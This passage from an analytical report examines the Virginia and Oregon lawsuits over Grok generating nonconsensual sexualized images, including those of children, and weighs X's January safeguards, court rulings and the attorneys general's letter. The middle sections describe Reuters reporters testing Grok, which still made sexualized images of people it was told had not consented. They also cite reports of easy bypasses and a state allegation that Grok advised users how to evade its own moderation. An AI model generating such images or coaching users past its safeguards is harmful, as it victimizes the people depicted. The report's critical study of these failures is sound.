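Those resubmissions could have inflated the January total. xAI was resubmitting old reports until about January 10, and it had more than 135,000 from 2025 to correct. If the CyberTipline counted them as new, and xAI sent most of them after New Year, they could account for much, or conceivably all, of the increase of 103,384. Oregon's argument would be stronger if its figures excluded them.

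Better detection could also have contributed. By January, news coverage had given users reason to report pictures and employees reason to look for them. Fernández mentions "proactive monitoring of public interactions with Grok" in his letter but doesn't say when it began.

The most likely explanation is that abuse and detection both increased, and resubmitted reports may have added to the total. Separate monthly figures for xAI and X Corp., excluding resubmissions, would be much more informative. The most useful figure would be the number of reports about images that Grok made, which the states could ask the companies for.

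### How long the images stayed online

On January 15, researchers at the center checked the 101 sexualized images of children in their sample and found that 29 were still public in posts on X, according to Holyrood. The "nearly 30 percent" in coverage of the lawsuits comes from this check. Because the sample included only 101 of these images, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 38 percent. If 29 percent is right for all 23,000, about 6,700 were still public that day.

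By then the newest pictures in the sample had been online for a week and the oldest for 17 days. The Record describes this as a week or more after the images "were flagged," which could suggest that someone had told X about them. Holyrood gives only the date of the check. It could matter in court whether X failed to act on a warning or its own systems failed to find the pictures.

The Record reports that many images remained available at separate web addresses after X took down the posts. The day before the center's check, X's Safety account had said the company removed high-priority content, including CSAM. The center didn't determine whether any of the 29 pictures was CSAM, so they don't prove that statement false. Still, X had left up a good deal of material that most people would expect it to remove.

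### How many people the images could have reached

The 550 million monthly users that Oregon cites are a potential audience for Grok's public posts, not a count of people who saw a sexualized image. The 117 million who used Grok's AI features include people who only asked it questions, so most of them may never have made an image.

Some evidence suggests that the audience was large. Conger and colleagues report that on January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other events could have contributed to the surge.

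Jones and Rayfield say Grok's output victimized millions of people, according to The Record. The image counts don't show that millions of people were pictured, because one person can appear in dozens of images and some images may not show a real person. The claim is easier to defend if the victims include X users who saw the images or believed the company's promises.

The estimates are also worldwide. Neither the center nor the Times estimated how many images people in Virginia or Oregon made, saw or appeared in. Those figures could matter if a court has to count violations in each state.

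## What did X and xAI change in January 2026, and did the changes work?

On January 9, 2026, X and xAI restricted the @grok account's image features to paying users. On January 14, X said the account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Sexualized pictures soon became much rarer in Grok's public posts. But when Reuters reporters tested the chatbot in late January, it still produced sexualized images in about two-thirds of their attempts. There is far less evidence about how Grok behaved in November, when the states sued.

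### The paywall of January 9

Grok's image features on X were free at first, with daily limits. On January 9, users on X began getting messages from Grok that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit pictures, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The standalone app still made them for free.

The paywall didn't cover all of X either. Users needed a subscription to ask @grok for an edit in a reply to a post, but *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* reported that X's own editing feature still worked without one. Pictures made that way didn't appear in Grok's public feed, but users could still share them. X declined to comment on whether it was working to close the gap.

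xAI introduced the limit to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to DW. Subscribers hand over payment details, which presumably makes an abuser easier to identify. That may deter some people, but it doesn't filter anything, and a subscriber willing to take the risk could ask for the same picture as before. Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective," reports Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

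Virginia's complaint goes further, alleging that the paywall did not stop users from making nonconsensual sexualized images and "simply made that generation profitable," as Rankin reports. The claim that the paywall did not stop users has good support, since free routes remained open on X and in the app. The claim about profit is weaker because anyone who wanted such an image could get one without paying, so xAI may have earned little from these requests. Subscription records from the days after January 9 would show how many people signed up and what they then asked Grok to make.

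### What X promised on January 14

The following Wednesday, X's Safety account announced "technological measures" to prevent the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis." The rule applied to all users, including subscribers. X also confirmed in the post that only subscribers could now create or edit images through the Grok account, according to TechSpot's *X has blocked Grok editing images real people* (2026).

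X also announced a geoblock, a restriction based on a user's location. According to the post, quoted by DW, X now blocked everyone from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever doing so was illegal. The block covered the @grok account and "Grok in X," the chatbot inside the social network.

The three measures therefore covered different products:

| Product | Paywall, from January 9 | Ban on revealing edits of real people, January 14 | Location block, January 14 |
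|---|---|---|---|
| @grok account on X | Covered | Covered, for all users | Covered where such images are illegal |
| Other Grok features inside X | Editing stayed free at first | Not covered by the wording | Covered where such images are illegal |
| Standalone app and website | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

X did not name the places where the location block applied, so users in Virginia or Oregon could not tell from the announcement whether it applied there. The wording also implied that Grok might keep generating such images of real people where no law forbade them.

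X promised only that one account on its platform would stop making certain edits. Some coverage made the promise sound broader. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) said xAI was stopping people from using the chatbot to create sexualized images of real people.

Virginia relies on this difference when it argues that the January statements were "false, deceptive or misleading" because the app and website stayed open. A careful reader could have noticed that the promise was about "the Grok account." But the account, the chatbot inside X and the app are all called Grok, and many people worried about their photos probably wouldn't have realized that a rule for one didn't apply to the others.

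### Grok's public posts after the changes

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53 percent around the turn of the year to below 10 percent by January 13–14. The estimate of 3 million sexualized images can't show whether the changes worked, because it covers a period that ended on January 8, the day before the paywall began.

Most of that fall must have happened before X announced its ban on revealing edits, so the ban can't be the main cause. The paywall alone doesn't explain it well either, because charging for images should reduce the number of pictures of every kind but wouldn't necessarily change the share that were sexualized. xAI may have already tightened its filters without saying so. Subscribers might also have wanted different pictures from other users, or people might have become more cautious once governments and journalists were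 watching.

On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that multiple reports suggested people could still use the X version of Grok to undress people in existing images despite the ban. TechSpot mentioned reports that the ban was easy to bypass. These complaints differ because if ordinary requests still worked, the ban was not fully in place when X announced it, but if only specially worded requests worked, X had a filter that failed to catch them.

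By the end of January, Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood of sexualised imagery," according to a Reuters investigation that The Independent published as *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The attorneys general who wrote to xAI on January 23, including Jones and Rayfield, acknowledged that its measures appeared to have reduced the volume of such images. Their acknowledgment makes it harder for Virginia and Oregon to argue that the January changes achieved nothing.

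However, they did not treat the problem as solved. The letter asked how xAI would ensure that Grok could no longer make NCII or CSAM, and how it would let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

Regulators abroad were also divided. Ofcom called the restrictions "a welcome development," and officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would "carefully assess these changes" and announced an investigation into X on January 26.

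Reducing the number of public images helped the people shown in them. Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times (2026) that earlier "nudifying tools" never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. An image made privately with Grok can still spread, but somebody has to choose to post it. In early January, @grok posted the image automatically, in a reply under the victim's own photo.

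### What happened when Reuters tested the chatbot

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, ran the most informative test of Grok after the changes. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They invented stories to go with the photographs and told Grok that the people pictured had not consented.

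In the first round, on January 14–16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In the second round, on January 27–28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67 percent).

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. With so few prompts, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The two rounds are therefore weak evidence of improvement but much better evidence that a large problem remained, because Grok complied with most requests both times.

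Of the 24 prompts that produced no sexualized image of the person, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no response, returned a generic error, or made a picture of a different, apparently invented person, which does not necessarily show that a filter blocked the request.

Reuters contrasted these results with Grok's public account but did not specify whether the reporters had used the app, the website or the chatbot inside X. This matters for judging whether X kept its January promise, because an image from the app would fall outside the ban on edits by the @grok account, even if it was the kind of image the public thought X had stopped.

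The test has other limits. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so many of the pictures might count only as nonconsensual sexualized images, a looser category than NCII. Two-thirds of the reporters were men, which may also have affected the results. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that xAI's changes stopped some of the more obvious requests but that users could still get around them. If the filters protected women better than men, the test might overstate how often requests about women succeeded. Reuters did not give separate results for men and women.

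Reuters also put identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. This strongly supports the states' claim that other developers had protections Grok lacked. The comparison dates from January, after xAI had begun tightening its controls, so it doesn't measure the difference in December, which was probably at least as large.

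These results also complicate the company's account of who was misusing Grok. According to Silverman, SpaceXSI said in its November statement that the people who used Grok Imagine for this material were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." The Reuters reporters told Grok plainly that the person in the photo had not consented, and in most cases Grok made the picture anyway. SpaceXSI could answer that it was talking about explicit images, which the reporters never requested.

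xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions. It repeatedly sent a standard reply: "Legacy Media Lies."

### The January 20 safeguards and the Dutch case

xAI gave a fuller account of its changes in a court case in Amsterdam. Its lawyers said at a hearing on March 12 that it had put stringent safeguards in place as of January 20, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). If that date is right, Reuters ran its first round before those safeguards and its second round about a week after them. They evidently did not stop the kind of request that Reuters was making, although they might have been aimed at nudity, which Reuters did not test.

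Offlimits, a Dutch center that deals with online sexual abuse, brought the case. The District Court of Amsterdam (2026) records that Offlimits wrote to the companies on February 4, demanding that they stop making and distributing undressed images of real people without consent, and asked for an emergency order on February 19. Offlimits demonstrated in court that Grok could make prohibited images, including images of children, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes*. xAI's lawyers replied that nobody could give a "100% guarantee" because malicious users keep finding ways around security measures.

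On March 26 the Dutch court found reasonable doubt about the companies' claim that they had made such images impossible. It barred xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit permission, with fines of €100,000 a day for noncompliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) puts the maximum total penalty at €10 million.

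This evidence is useful, but it differs from the Reuters test. Offlimits needed to show that Grok could still make prohibited images. One successful demonstration can do that, but it can't show how often Grok complied with such requests. The ruling was also preliminary and applied Dutch law, so it doesn't establish that X misled anyone in Virginia or Oregon.

The order could still help the states because it required X and xAI to explain to Offlimits in writing how they had complied. Any such explanation should describe the safeguards the companies said they were using that spring, and Jones and Rayfield could compare it with the companies' public statements at the time.

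### What changed between June and September

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published his findings on Grok on June 11, after an investigation that began in January. He found that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). According to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), he also considered the safeguards then in use to be insufficient. The companies disputed his findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited how people could use Grok.

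Dufresne credited X Corp. and xAI with reducing the risk since January. According to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* (2026), the steps included a process for anticipating privacy problems with image generators and other new products. This reform is useful if xAI follows it, because the company would have to consider misuse before a release instead of writing rules after the damage has begun, as it did in January.

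The commissioner wanted xAI to suspend Grok Imagine, both on X and as a standalone product, until it could show that its safeguards prevented sexualized deepfakes. xAI refused, but agreed to send quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the safeguards worked, until it had fully resolved the problem, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

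The audits matter to Oregon's case because the state says Grok lacked independent third-party evaluation. xAI can now cite its commitment to provide it, but it made that commitment about six months after the December release and at a regulator's request. The commitment would be much more valuable if the auditors could choose their own tests and publish how often Grok failed them. The commissioner cannot force the companies to comply with his recommendations.

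In August, xAI released Imagine Image 2.0, a new image model with more precise editing, on the web and in its iPhone app, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026). The Reuters results therefore describe an older tool, and the January success rates shouldn't be treated as Grok's current ones. The new model might produce more convincing fakes, but xAI could also have released it with better filters. A list of features doesn't establish either.

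The Canadian child-protection group that found Grok generating banned content in September ran its tests after that release. Its finding is more recent than Reuters' but, without a success rate, is less useful for judging the scale of the problem.

### Could Grok still make these images in November?

According to The Record, both states allege that Grok could still produce nonconsensual intimate images and other nonconsensual sexualized images even though Musk had assured the public and regulators that it no longer could. Oregon's complaint cites tests and investigations carried out after the January changes, in which Grok still generated sexualized images "in some circumstances," in Silverman's words. Virginia's own investigators also found that Grok moderated images inconsistently.

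Neither state's public account gives a success rate for November, and no news organization or researcher appears to have published one for the autumn. The evidence indicates that Grok's safeguards still failed some of the time, but it doesn't show whether they failed as often as in January.

The most serious allegation about the current product is that Grok "even advises users how to circumvent its own limited moderation measures." SpaceXSI blames people who work hard to defeat its protections, but that defense would be much weaker if the company's own chatbot was helping them. The allegation also goes beyond Virginia's complaint about users trading bypass prompts. Every AI developer has to deal with such trading, and it is fair to judge them on how quickly they close the gaps. A chatbot that tells users how to get around its own safeguards is a design failure that the developer could look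 for before release.

The weight this allegation deserves depends on whether Grok's advice worked and how often Grok gave it. A chatbot might produce plausible advice that does nothing, and Grok might have given its advice once in a long conversation or every time someone asked. The states would need to show the exchanges and, ideally, reproduce them.

SpaceXSI says its current system screens every prompt and output with classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories such as permitted and forbidden. It says its protections should block every request for "explicit images" of children or real people, and that it keeps testing and adjusting them. If users still try to make such material, the company says, it acts against their accounts and notifies law enforcement.

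A system with both checks would be a sensible answer, at least for the present, to Oregon's allegation that Grok lacked prompt and output filtering. But because it says "explicit", the November description is narrower in one respect than X's January promise, which covered revealing clothing. A picture of a real person in a bikini could break the January rule for the @grok account and still pass a filter that blocks only explicit images.

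### False promises and imperfect safeguards

A safeguard can fail without making the company's statements about it false. If a filter stopped 99 percent of forbidden requests, 1,000 out of every 100,000 would still get through, which would be terrible for the people pictured. But a company that had said only that it screened every request would have been telling the truth.

X's statement on January 14 that it had "implemented" measures would be false if X had put nothing effective in place for the @grok account that day, but true, though incomplete, if the measures existed and sometimes failed. Early reports of continued edits give the states some reason to investigate. The later drop in public images makes it hard to believe that X and xAI did nothing.

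Virginia's better argument is that X's post failed to disclose that the new rule on edits did not cover the app or the website. This would have mattered to a person deciding whether her photographs were now safe, since a stranger could save a picture from X and take it to either one. On this theory, Virginia needs to persuade the court that an accurate statement about one product gave people a false impression of the rest, without having to prove that the filter on the @grok account was a sham.

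Musk reportedly said that Grok could no longer make such images. If he said this without qualification, and meant the app and website as well as X, one verified example from after that date would prove him wrong. His exact wording matters because a promise about "naked" or "illegal" images would not cover everything that Reuters obtained.

xAI's lawyers were probably right to tell the Dutch court that no developer can guarantee a perfect filter. It is a reasonable defense of a product that sometimes fails. But it is also a good reason not to tell the public that the product cannot do something, and the companies may find it difficult to defend both positions in Richmond and Portland.

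## How did the states move from a warning letter to a lawsuit?

Consumer groups asked for an investigation of Grok Imagine in August 2025, four months before xAI opened its image tools to everyone. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI with four demands. Ten months later, two of them, from Virginia and Oregon, sued. Their path from the letter to a lawsuit is fairly easy to trace, but why the other 33 have not sued is harder to explain.

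### The consumer groups' requests

The Consumer Federation of America led the fifteen groups that called for an investigation on August 15, 2025. Grok Imagine was still part of a standalone app at the time.

On January 5, 2026, Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, renewed the August request. By then the @grok account was making nonconsensual intimate images at users' request in a public feed. "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?" Winters asked. The question suggests that the earlier request had achieved little. Winters listed regulators who had begun to act in India, Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe, but none in the United States.

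Some of Winters's arguments reappear in the November lawsuits. Winters rejected the idea of an AI "gone rogue" and blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company, much as Virginia and Oregon now do. Winters also accused xAI of breaking laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, the kind of law both states eventually sued under. Nothing shows that Jones or Rayfield took the idea from the federation, and it would have occurred to most attorneys general anyway.

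The August request could help the states show that the harm was foreseeable, because fifteen organizations had objected to the product months before the December release. But the organizations wrote to enforcement offices, so the states would still need evidence that someone at xAI knew about the request.

### What the 35 attorneys general wrote

In December 2025, a group of states had already urged 13 large technology companies to reform their chatbots, according to Morristown Minute, a New Jersey news site. The National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) reports that on January 13, eight US senators wrote to X and other AI companies about nonconsensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images.

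Representatives of xAI then met a group of attorneys general to discuss Grok. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, took part and afterwards helped write the letter of January 23, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change to Grok's Unchecked*. He led the effort with the attorneys general of Connecticut, North Carolina and Utah. Two of the four leaders were Democrats and two, including Sunday, were Republicans. Oregon and Virginia were among the 31 states whose attorneys general signed the letter, along with those of the District of Columbia and three US territories.

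The attorneys general gave two reasons for singling out Grok when other AI tools had similar problems. They cited evidence that it had "promoted and facilitated" the making and public spread of these images, and they said it had made creating them as easy as clicking a button. They also accused xAI of repeatedly using Grok's ability to produce explicit content as a selling point.

The letter's best-known phrase is "a feature, not a bug". Kelley Drye, a law firm, ties it to the explicit content that xAI designed into its models. CNHI's *Pa.'s Sunday joins AGs' call on Musk's xAI to disable chatbot* quotes a harsher passage, in which the attorneys general wrote that Grok's ability to make nonconsensual intimate images "appeared to be a feature, not a bug." Rayfield's use of the phrase in November was therefore less of an escalation than it would seem from Kelley Drye's summary. He dropped the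 cautious "appeared" and applied the phrase to the missing safeguards, but Republicans had already signed a letter making the same basic accusation.

### The four demands

The attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Kelley Drye notes that putting the feature behind a paywall would not be enough. The attorneys general also asked how xAI would remove existing images, take action against the users responsible (including reporting them to the authorities), and let X users control whether Grok could edit their content.

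The states complained that X had failed to act on users' requests to take images down. They told xAI that it "must do more than disable" the use of the tools that had made the pictures. A federal law, the Take It Down Act, would make removal on request a legal duty enforceable from May 2026.

User control would let people switch off editing, so their protection wouldn't depend on a filter detecting every abusive request. However, a setting on X could do little for someone without an account, or about photos that people upload to Grok's app or website.

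The letter did not legally oblige xAI to do any of this. The attorneys general warned that Grok's output might break civil and criminal laws on intimate images and child abuse material, but they requested information without issuing subpoenas. Kelley Drye describes this as using "the power of the pen and press" and notes that attorneys general write such letters even when they may have no clear route to a lawsuit.

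The signers also described xAI differently in their own announcements. Sunday was "encouraged by xAI's willingness to meet" and called the company an "industry pioneer and leader." Brian Schwalb of the District of Columbia said X had "encouraged and profited from" mass-produced deepfake pornography, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) attributed its account of the abuse to media reports and used the word "alleged." All 35 offices agreed on the letter, but they were not necessarily equally close to suing.

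### How xAI responded

No written reply from xAI appears to be public. The company's known responses mostly came before the letter. It met the attorneys general, restricted some image features in mid-January and, according to CNHI, stressed that it already worked to find, remove and report child abuse material. Its lawyers later said its stringent safeguards dated from January 20, three days before the letter.

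The attorneys general quoted X's promise to stop the @grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, but said they were concerned that its efforts "may not have completely solved the issues." Reuters' second round of tests, four days later, supported that concern.

Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation of Child Sexual* (2026) reports that SpaceX has sued at least two people in the United States, alleging that they used Grok to make CSAM.

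| Demand | What later evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Stop Grok from making NCII and CSAM | Grok's public posts improved, but both states allege that it could still make NCII in November |
| Remove existing images | X says it removes prohibited content; nobody has published a count of what remains from January |
| Act against users | SpaceXSI says it acts against accounts and notifies police; SpaceX has sued at least two people |
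| Let X users control Grok's edits | Unclear |

The company can point to the most action on the third demand, which also best fits its position that the people misusing Grok are chiefly to blame. Suing users may deter others, but it does not fix a weak filter.

### Where the state investigations stand

California opened the most prominent state investigation. MLex's *X Corp.'s Grok under investigation by California AG* (2026) dates the announcement to January 13. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office would determine "whether and how xAI violated the law." He did not sign the joint letter sent ten days later, perhaps because he was already investigating, but he does not seem to have given a reason.

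The investigation was still open in April, according to The Jerusalem Post, and Bonta does not appear to have announced a result since. He might be preparing a case, negotiating or finding the evidence harder to use than he expected. Investigations of this kind often go quiet for months, so the silence isn't evidence for one explanation over another.

Kelley Drye noted in late January that most of the letter's signers had not announced a formal investigation. Claims Journal writes that several attorneys general had announced one by November, but it does not name them. None of those states appears to have sued the company or settled with it.

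Much less is public about how Virginia and Oregon investigated. Virginia's investigators tested Grok themselves rather than relying only on press reports, but public accounts do not establish when the inquiry by Jones's office began. Oregon's complaint relies on tests and investigations from after the January changes. The dates could matter if the companies argue that the states ignored later improvements.

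### What regulators abroad did

Foreign governments generally moved sooner. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary blocks in early January, and Malaysia later lifted its block. Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations that month, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened one in February. In April, The Jerusalem Post reported that inquiries in Britain, Canada and Brazil were continuing and that Musk had ignored a summons from French prosecutors. The Dutch court order in March and the Canadian privacy commissioner's findings in June are the firmest outcomes so far. Ofcom and the European Commission do not appear to have announced final decisions.

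### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and its disclosures about Grok became more specific over the following months. Companies disclose serious risks to investors partly to protect themselves from later claims that they hid those risks, so a disclosure is not an admission of wrongdoing.

In April, SpaceX warned that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could lead to lawsuits and loss of access to some markets, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It said it had already lost access to some, presumably referring to the countries that had blocked Grok. SpaceX gave the Irish investigation as an example of such an inquiry. It was not clear whether the company thought all its businesses could lose access to markets or only xAI.

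By August, SpaceX had included cases over Grok's sexualized deepfakes among the legal costs in its first quarterly report, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026). The company had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs. That sum also covers disputes over privacy and intellectual property, so it is not an estimate of what Grok's images will cost the company.

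In October, SpaceX told investors that Virginia was considering legal action, as Stanciuc reports. Stanciuc does not mention a similar disclosure about Oregon.

SpaceX may have learned of Virginia's plans through a formal notice. The Virginia Consumer Protection Act generally requires the attorney general to tell a company in writing that a suit is likely. The company then has a chance to show that it did not break the law or to sign a promise to comply. If Jones followed that procedure, SpaceX could have tried to settle before November. Neither side has described settlement talks.

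These disclosures would do little to prove what xAI knew when it released the December tools, because SpaceX made all of them afterwards. They are better evidence that the parent company understood the legal risk from April, which could matter if the states prove that Grok was still producing NCII in the autumn.

### Matthew Platkin's law firm

Both states hired the firm of Matthew Platkin, who became New Jersey's attorney general in 2022. He started it in Newark after leaving office, with two partners, Angela Cai and Ravi Ramanathan, and one other lawyer, according to Insurance Journal (2026). NJBIZ's *Former NJ AG Platkin launches Newark law firm* reports that he says its mission is to hold "the world's most powerful corporations and institutions accountable."

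Platkin knows how states build cases together, having led or joined as many as 40 lawsuits against the Trump administration as attorney general. He also brought corruption charges against George Norcross, a powerful New Jersey Democrat, which would weaken any claim by critics of the Grok suits that his record against Trump shows partisanship. State courts threw out the charges against Norcross.

Sharing a firm probably made it easier for Virginia and Oregon to coordinate their filings and use the same evidence. It also gave them extra lawyers for a dispute with a very wealthy opponent. The public accounts don't establish whether Platkin's firm brought the idea to the states or the states approached the firm, and they don't give the terms of payment. Private firms sometimes represent states for a share of the money recovered. Such an arrangement would give the firm a financial interest in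 a large award or settlement, so the contracts would be worth seeing.

Rayfield has faced questions about outside lawyers in another case. In 2025, Oregon sued the cryptocurrency company Coinbase with the help of two private firms. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that the firms and their employees had together given thousands of dollars to his campaign, and that officials had not clearly explained why Oregon chose them. Coinbase sued for public records. Nothing comparable has emerged about Platkin's firm, and the Coinbase dispute does not show whether the claims against SpaceX are sound.

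### Why two Democrats sued when both parties signed

Before the filings, Jones told Reuters that "in the absence of federal action, AGs have stepped into the breach," according to Claims Journal. His account is largely fair, though it leaves out the federal Take It Down Act. That law deals with images that already exist, while the two states want to change how the companies build and promote the tool that makes them.

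His explanation fits a wider pattern. *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), a survey by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes Democratic attorneys general stepping in where they think federal enforcement has fallen short, including in consumer protection. Rayfield has also led twelve states in a suit against the Trump administration over its tariffs. The Oregon Department of Justice gives a nonpartisan reason for the Grok case, presenting it as part of his existing child-safety programme.

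Party can't be the whole explanation, because most Democratic signers have not sued either. New York, Washington, Illinois and Rhode Island are among the states that most often lead Democratic coalitions, according to Gibson Dunn. All four signed the January letter, but none appears to have sued over Grok. Republicans also bring this kind of lawsuit. Jason Miyares, Jones's Republican predecessor, sued TikTok under the same Virginia law.

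A difference in readiness may explain more. Virginia had done its own testing, and both states had hired a firm that litigates against large companies. Other attorneys general may be negotiating privately, or waiting to see whether judges in Richmond and Portland accept the legal theory before they spend money on it. A state that waits can reuse a successful argument and avoid the cost of a failed one, but its residents have no court order against the company in the meantime. This is all inference, since no attorney general seems to have publicly explained a decision not to sue.

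The choice of law may also have helped. Kelley Drye expected states to keep looking for constitutional ways to regulate AI while dealing with a December 2025 federal executive order on state regulation. Jones and Rayfield used general business conduct laws that long predate Grok. Those laws are presumably harder to attack as interference with AI policy than a new statute written for chatbots.

In January, the attorneys general were asking for assurances that new safeguards would work. Press investigations and foreign rulings over the following months gave Jones and Rayfield a much better case in November than they would have had in January. That helps explain the timing of the lawsuits, but not why Virginia and Oregon were the states that sued, since every other signer had access to the same material.

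## Why are SpaceX, SpaceX Super Intelligence and X Corp. all defendants?

SpaceXSI makes Grok, X Corp. runs the platform where Grok posted its images, and SpaceX owns both. The case against SpaceX is the hardest to make because the company didn't buy the other two businesses until February 2, 2026. Grok had posted an estimated 3 million sexualized images during a period that ended 25 days earlier.

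### How SpaceX came to own Grok and X

Musk's AI company and his social network were separate businesses until March 28, 2025, when X.AI Holdings Corp. bought X's parent, X Holdings Corp., according to Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika*, a consultancy's analysis of the deals. Grok Imagine came out that summer, so one corporate group owned both the image tool and the platform throughout the events at the center of the lawsuits. When the 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January 2026, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) described the company as the owner of both X and Grok.

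Ten days after that letter, Musk announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reports that the stated aim was to build data centers in space. SpaceX then went public and joined the Nasdaq on June 12.

SpaceX's AI company had three names between February and early October, according to *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time* (Lange, 2026). On October 4, Musk said that the unit, then called SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that he did so after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence." Musk gave no timeline, according to *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), but by November 23 Oregon was suing two companies under the new name. The renaming does not affect liability,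 since a company remains responsible for what it did under an earlier name.

### Who owns X Corp. now

Press accounts describe X's ownership differently. Stanciuc places X inside SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., while Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026) says only that SpaceX owns X. The Oregon Department of Justice adds to the confusion by using "xAI" for the AI and social media subsidiaries together.

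SpaceX's filings show that X belongs to SpaceX. In its quarterly report of August 4, quoted by The Primer Desk, SpaceX divides itself into three segments (Space, Connectivity and AI) and lists X with Grok under AI. But a segment is a way of grouping results for investors, not a legal entity, so the listing doesn't establish which subsidiary holds X Corp.'s shares.

Stanciuc and Raw Story could therefore both be right if SpaceXSI owns X Corp. directly and SpaceX is the ultimate parent. The ownership structure makes little difference to the lawsuits, because X Corp. is a separate company and the states can sue it regardless of who owns it.

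### The companies each state sued

Oregon names four defendants, according to Silverman: Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX's full legal name), X Corp., and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, one a corporation and the other an LLC (limited liability company). *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) lists Virginia's defendants as SpaceX, X and xAI. The two lists cover the same businesses, but Blair and Lewis use the AI company's old name, xAI, and do not distinguish the corporation from the LLC.

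Those two SpaceXSI companies are presumably X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC under new names. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a trade-secrets case identifies them as separate Nevada companies. The City of Baltimore sued both in March, along with X Corp. and SpaceX. Naming both is a sensible precaution because one might employ Grok's developers while the other holds the contracts with Grok's users.

| Defendant | Role | What the states allege |
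|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and LLC | Make Grok | Left out standard safeguards, marketed spicy mode and misled the public about Grok's safety |
| X Corp. | Runs X | Spread the images, and made false promises about "zero tolerance" and the January limits |
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. | Parent since February 2026 | Allowed Grok and X to create, host and share the images, and knowingly designed an unsafe product |

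Musk is not on either state's list of defendants, so the summary attached to Johnson's article, which said he was a defendant, was probably wrong. He still features heavily in the allegations. Virginia claims that he led the strategy on sexual content, according to The Record. Courts can often hold executives personally liable for deceptive practices they directed, so the states might try to add him later if the evidence is strong enough. Leaving him out for now avoids a separate dispute over his personal role, and the states can still seek his testimony.

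### The problem with the dates

SpaceX did not yet own xAI or X Corp. when xAI released the spicy setting, when xAI opened its image tools to everyone in December, or when X announced its new limits in January. The fact that Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI did not make either company responsible for the other.

The attorneys general tend to skip over this. Rayfield said SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place." The Virginia Attorney General's Office describes SpaceX as the developer of Grok's language models. Both descriptions might fit later versions of Grok, but not the product that caused the outcry in January.

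The timing is a problem only for the claims against SpaceX. SpaceXSI and X Corp. can still be held liable for their own conduct despite the change of owner.

### How a parent company can be liable

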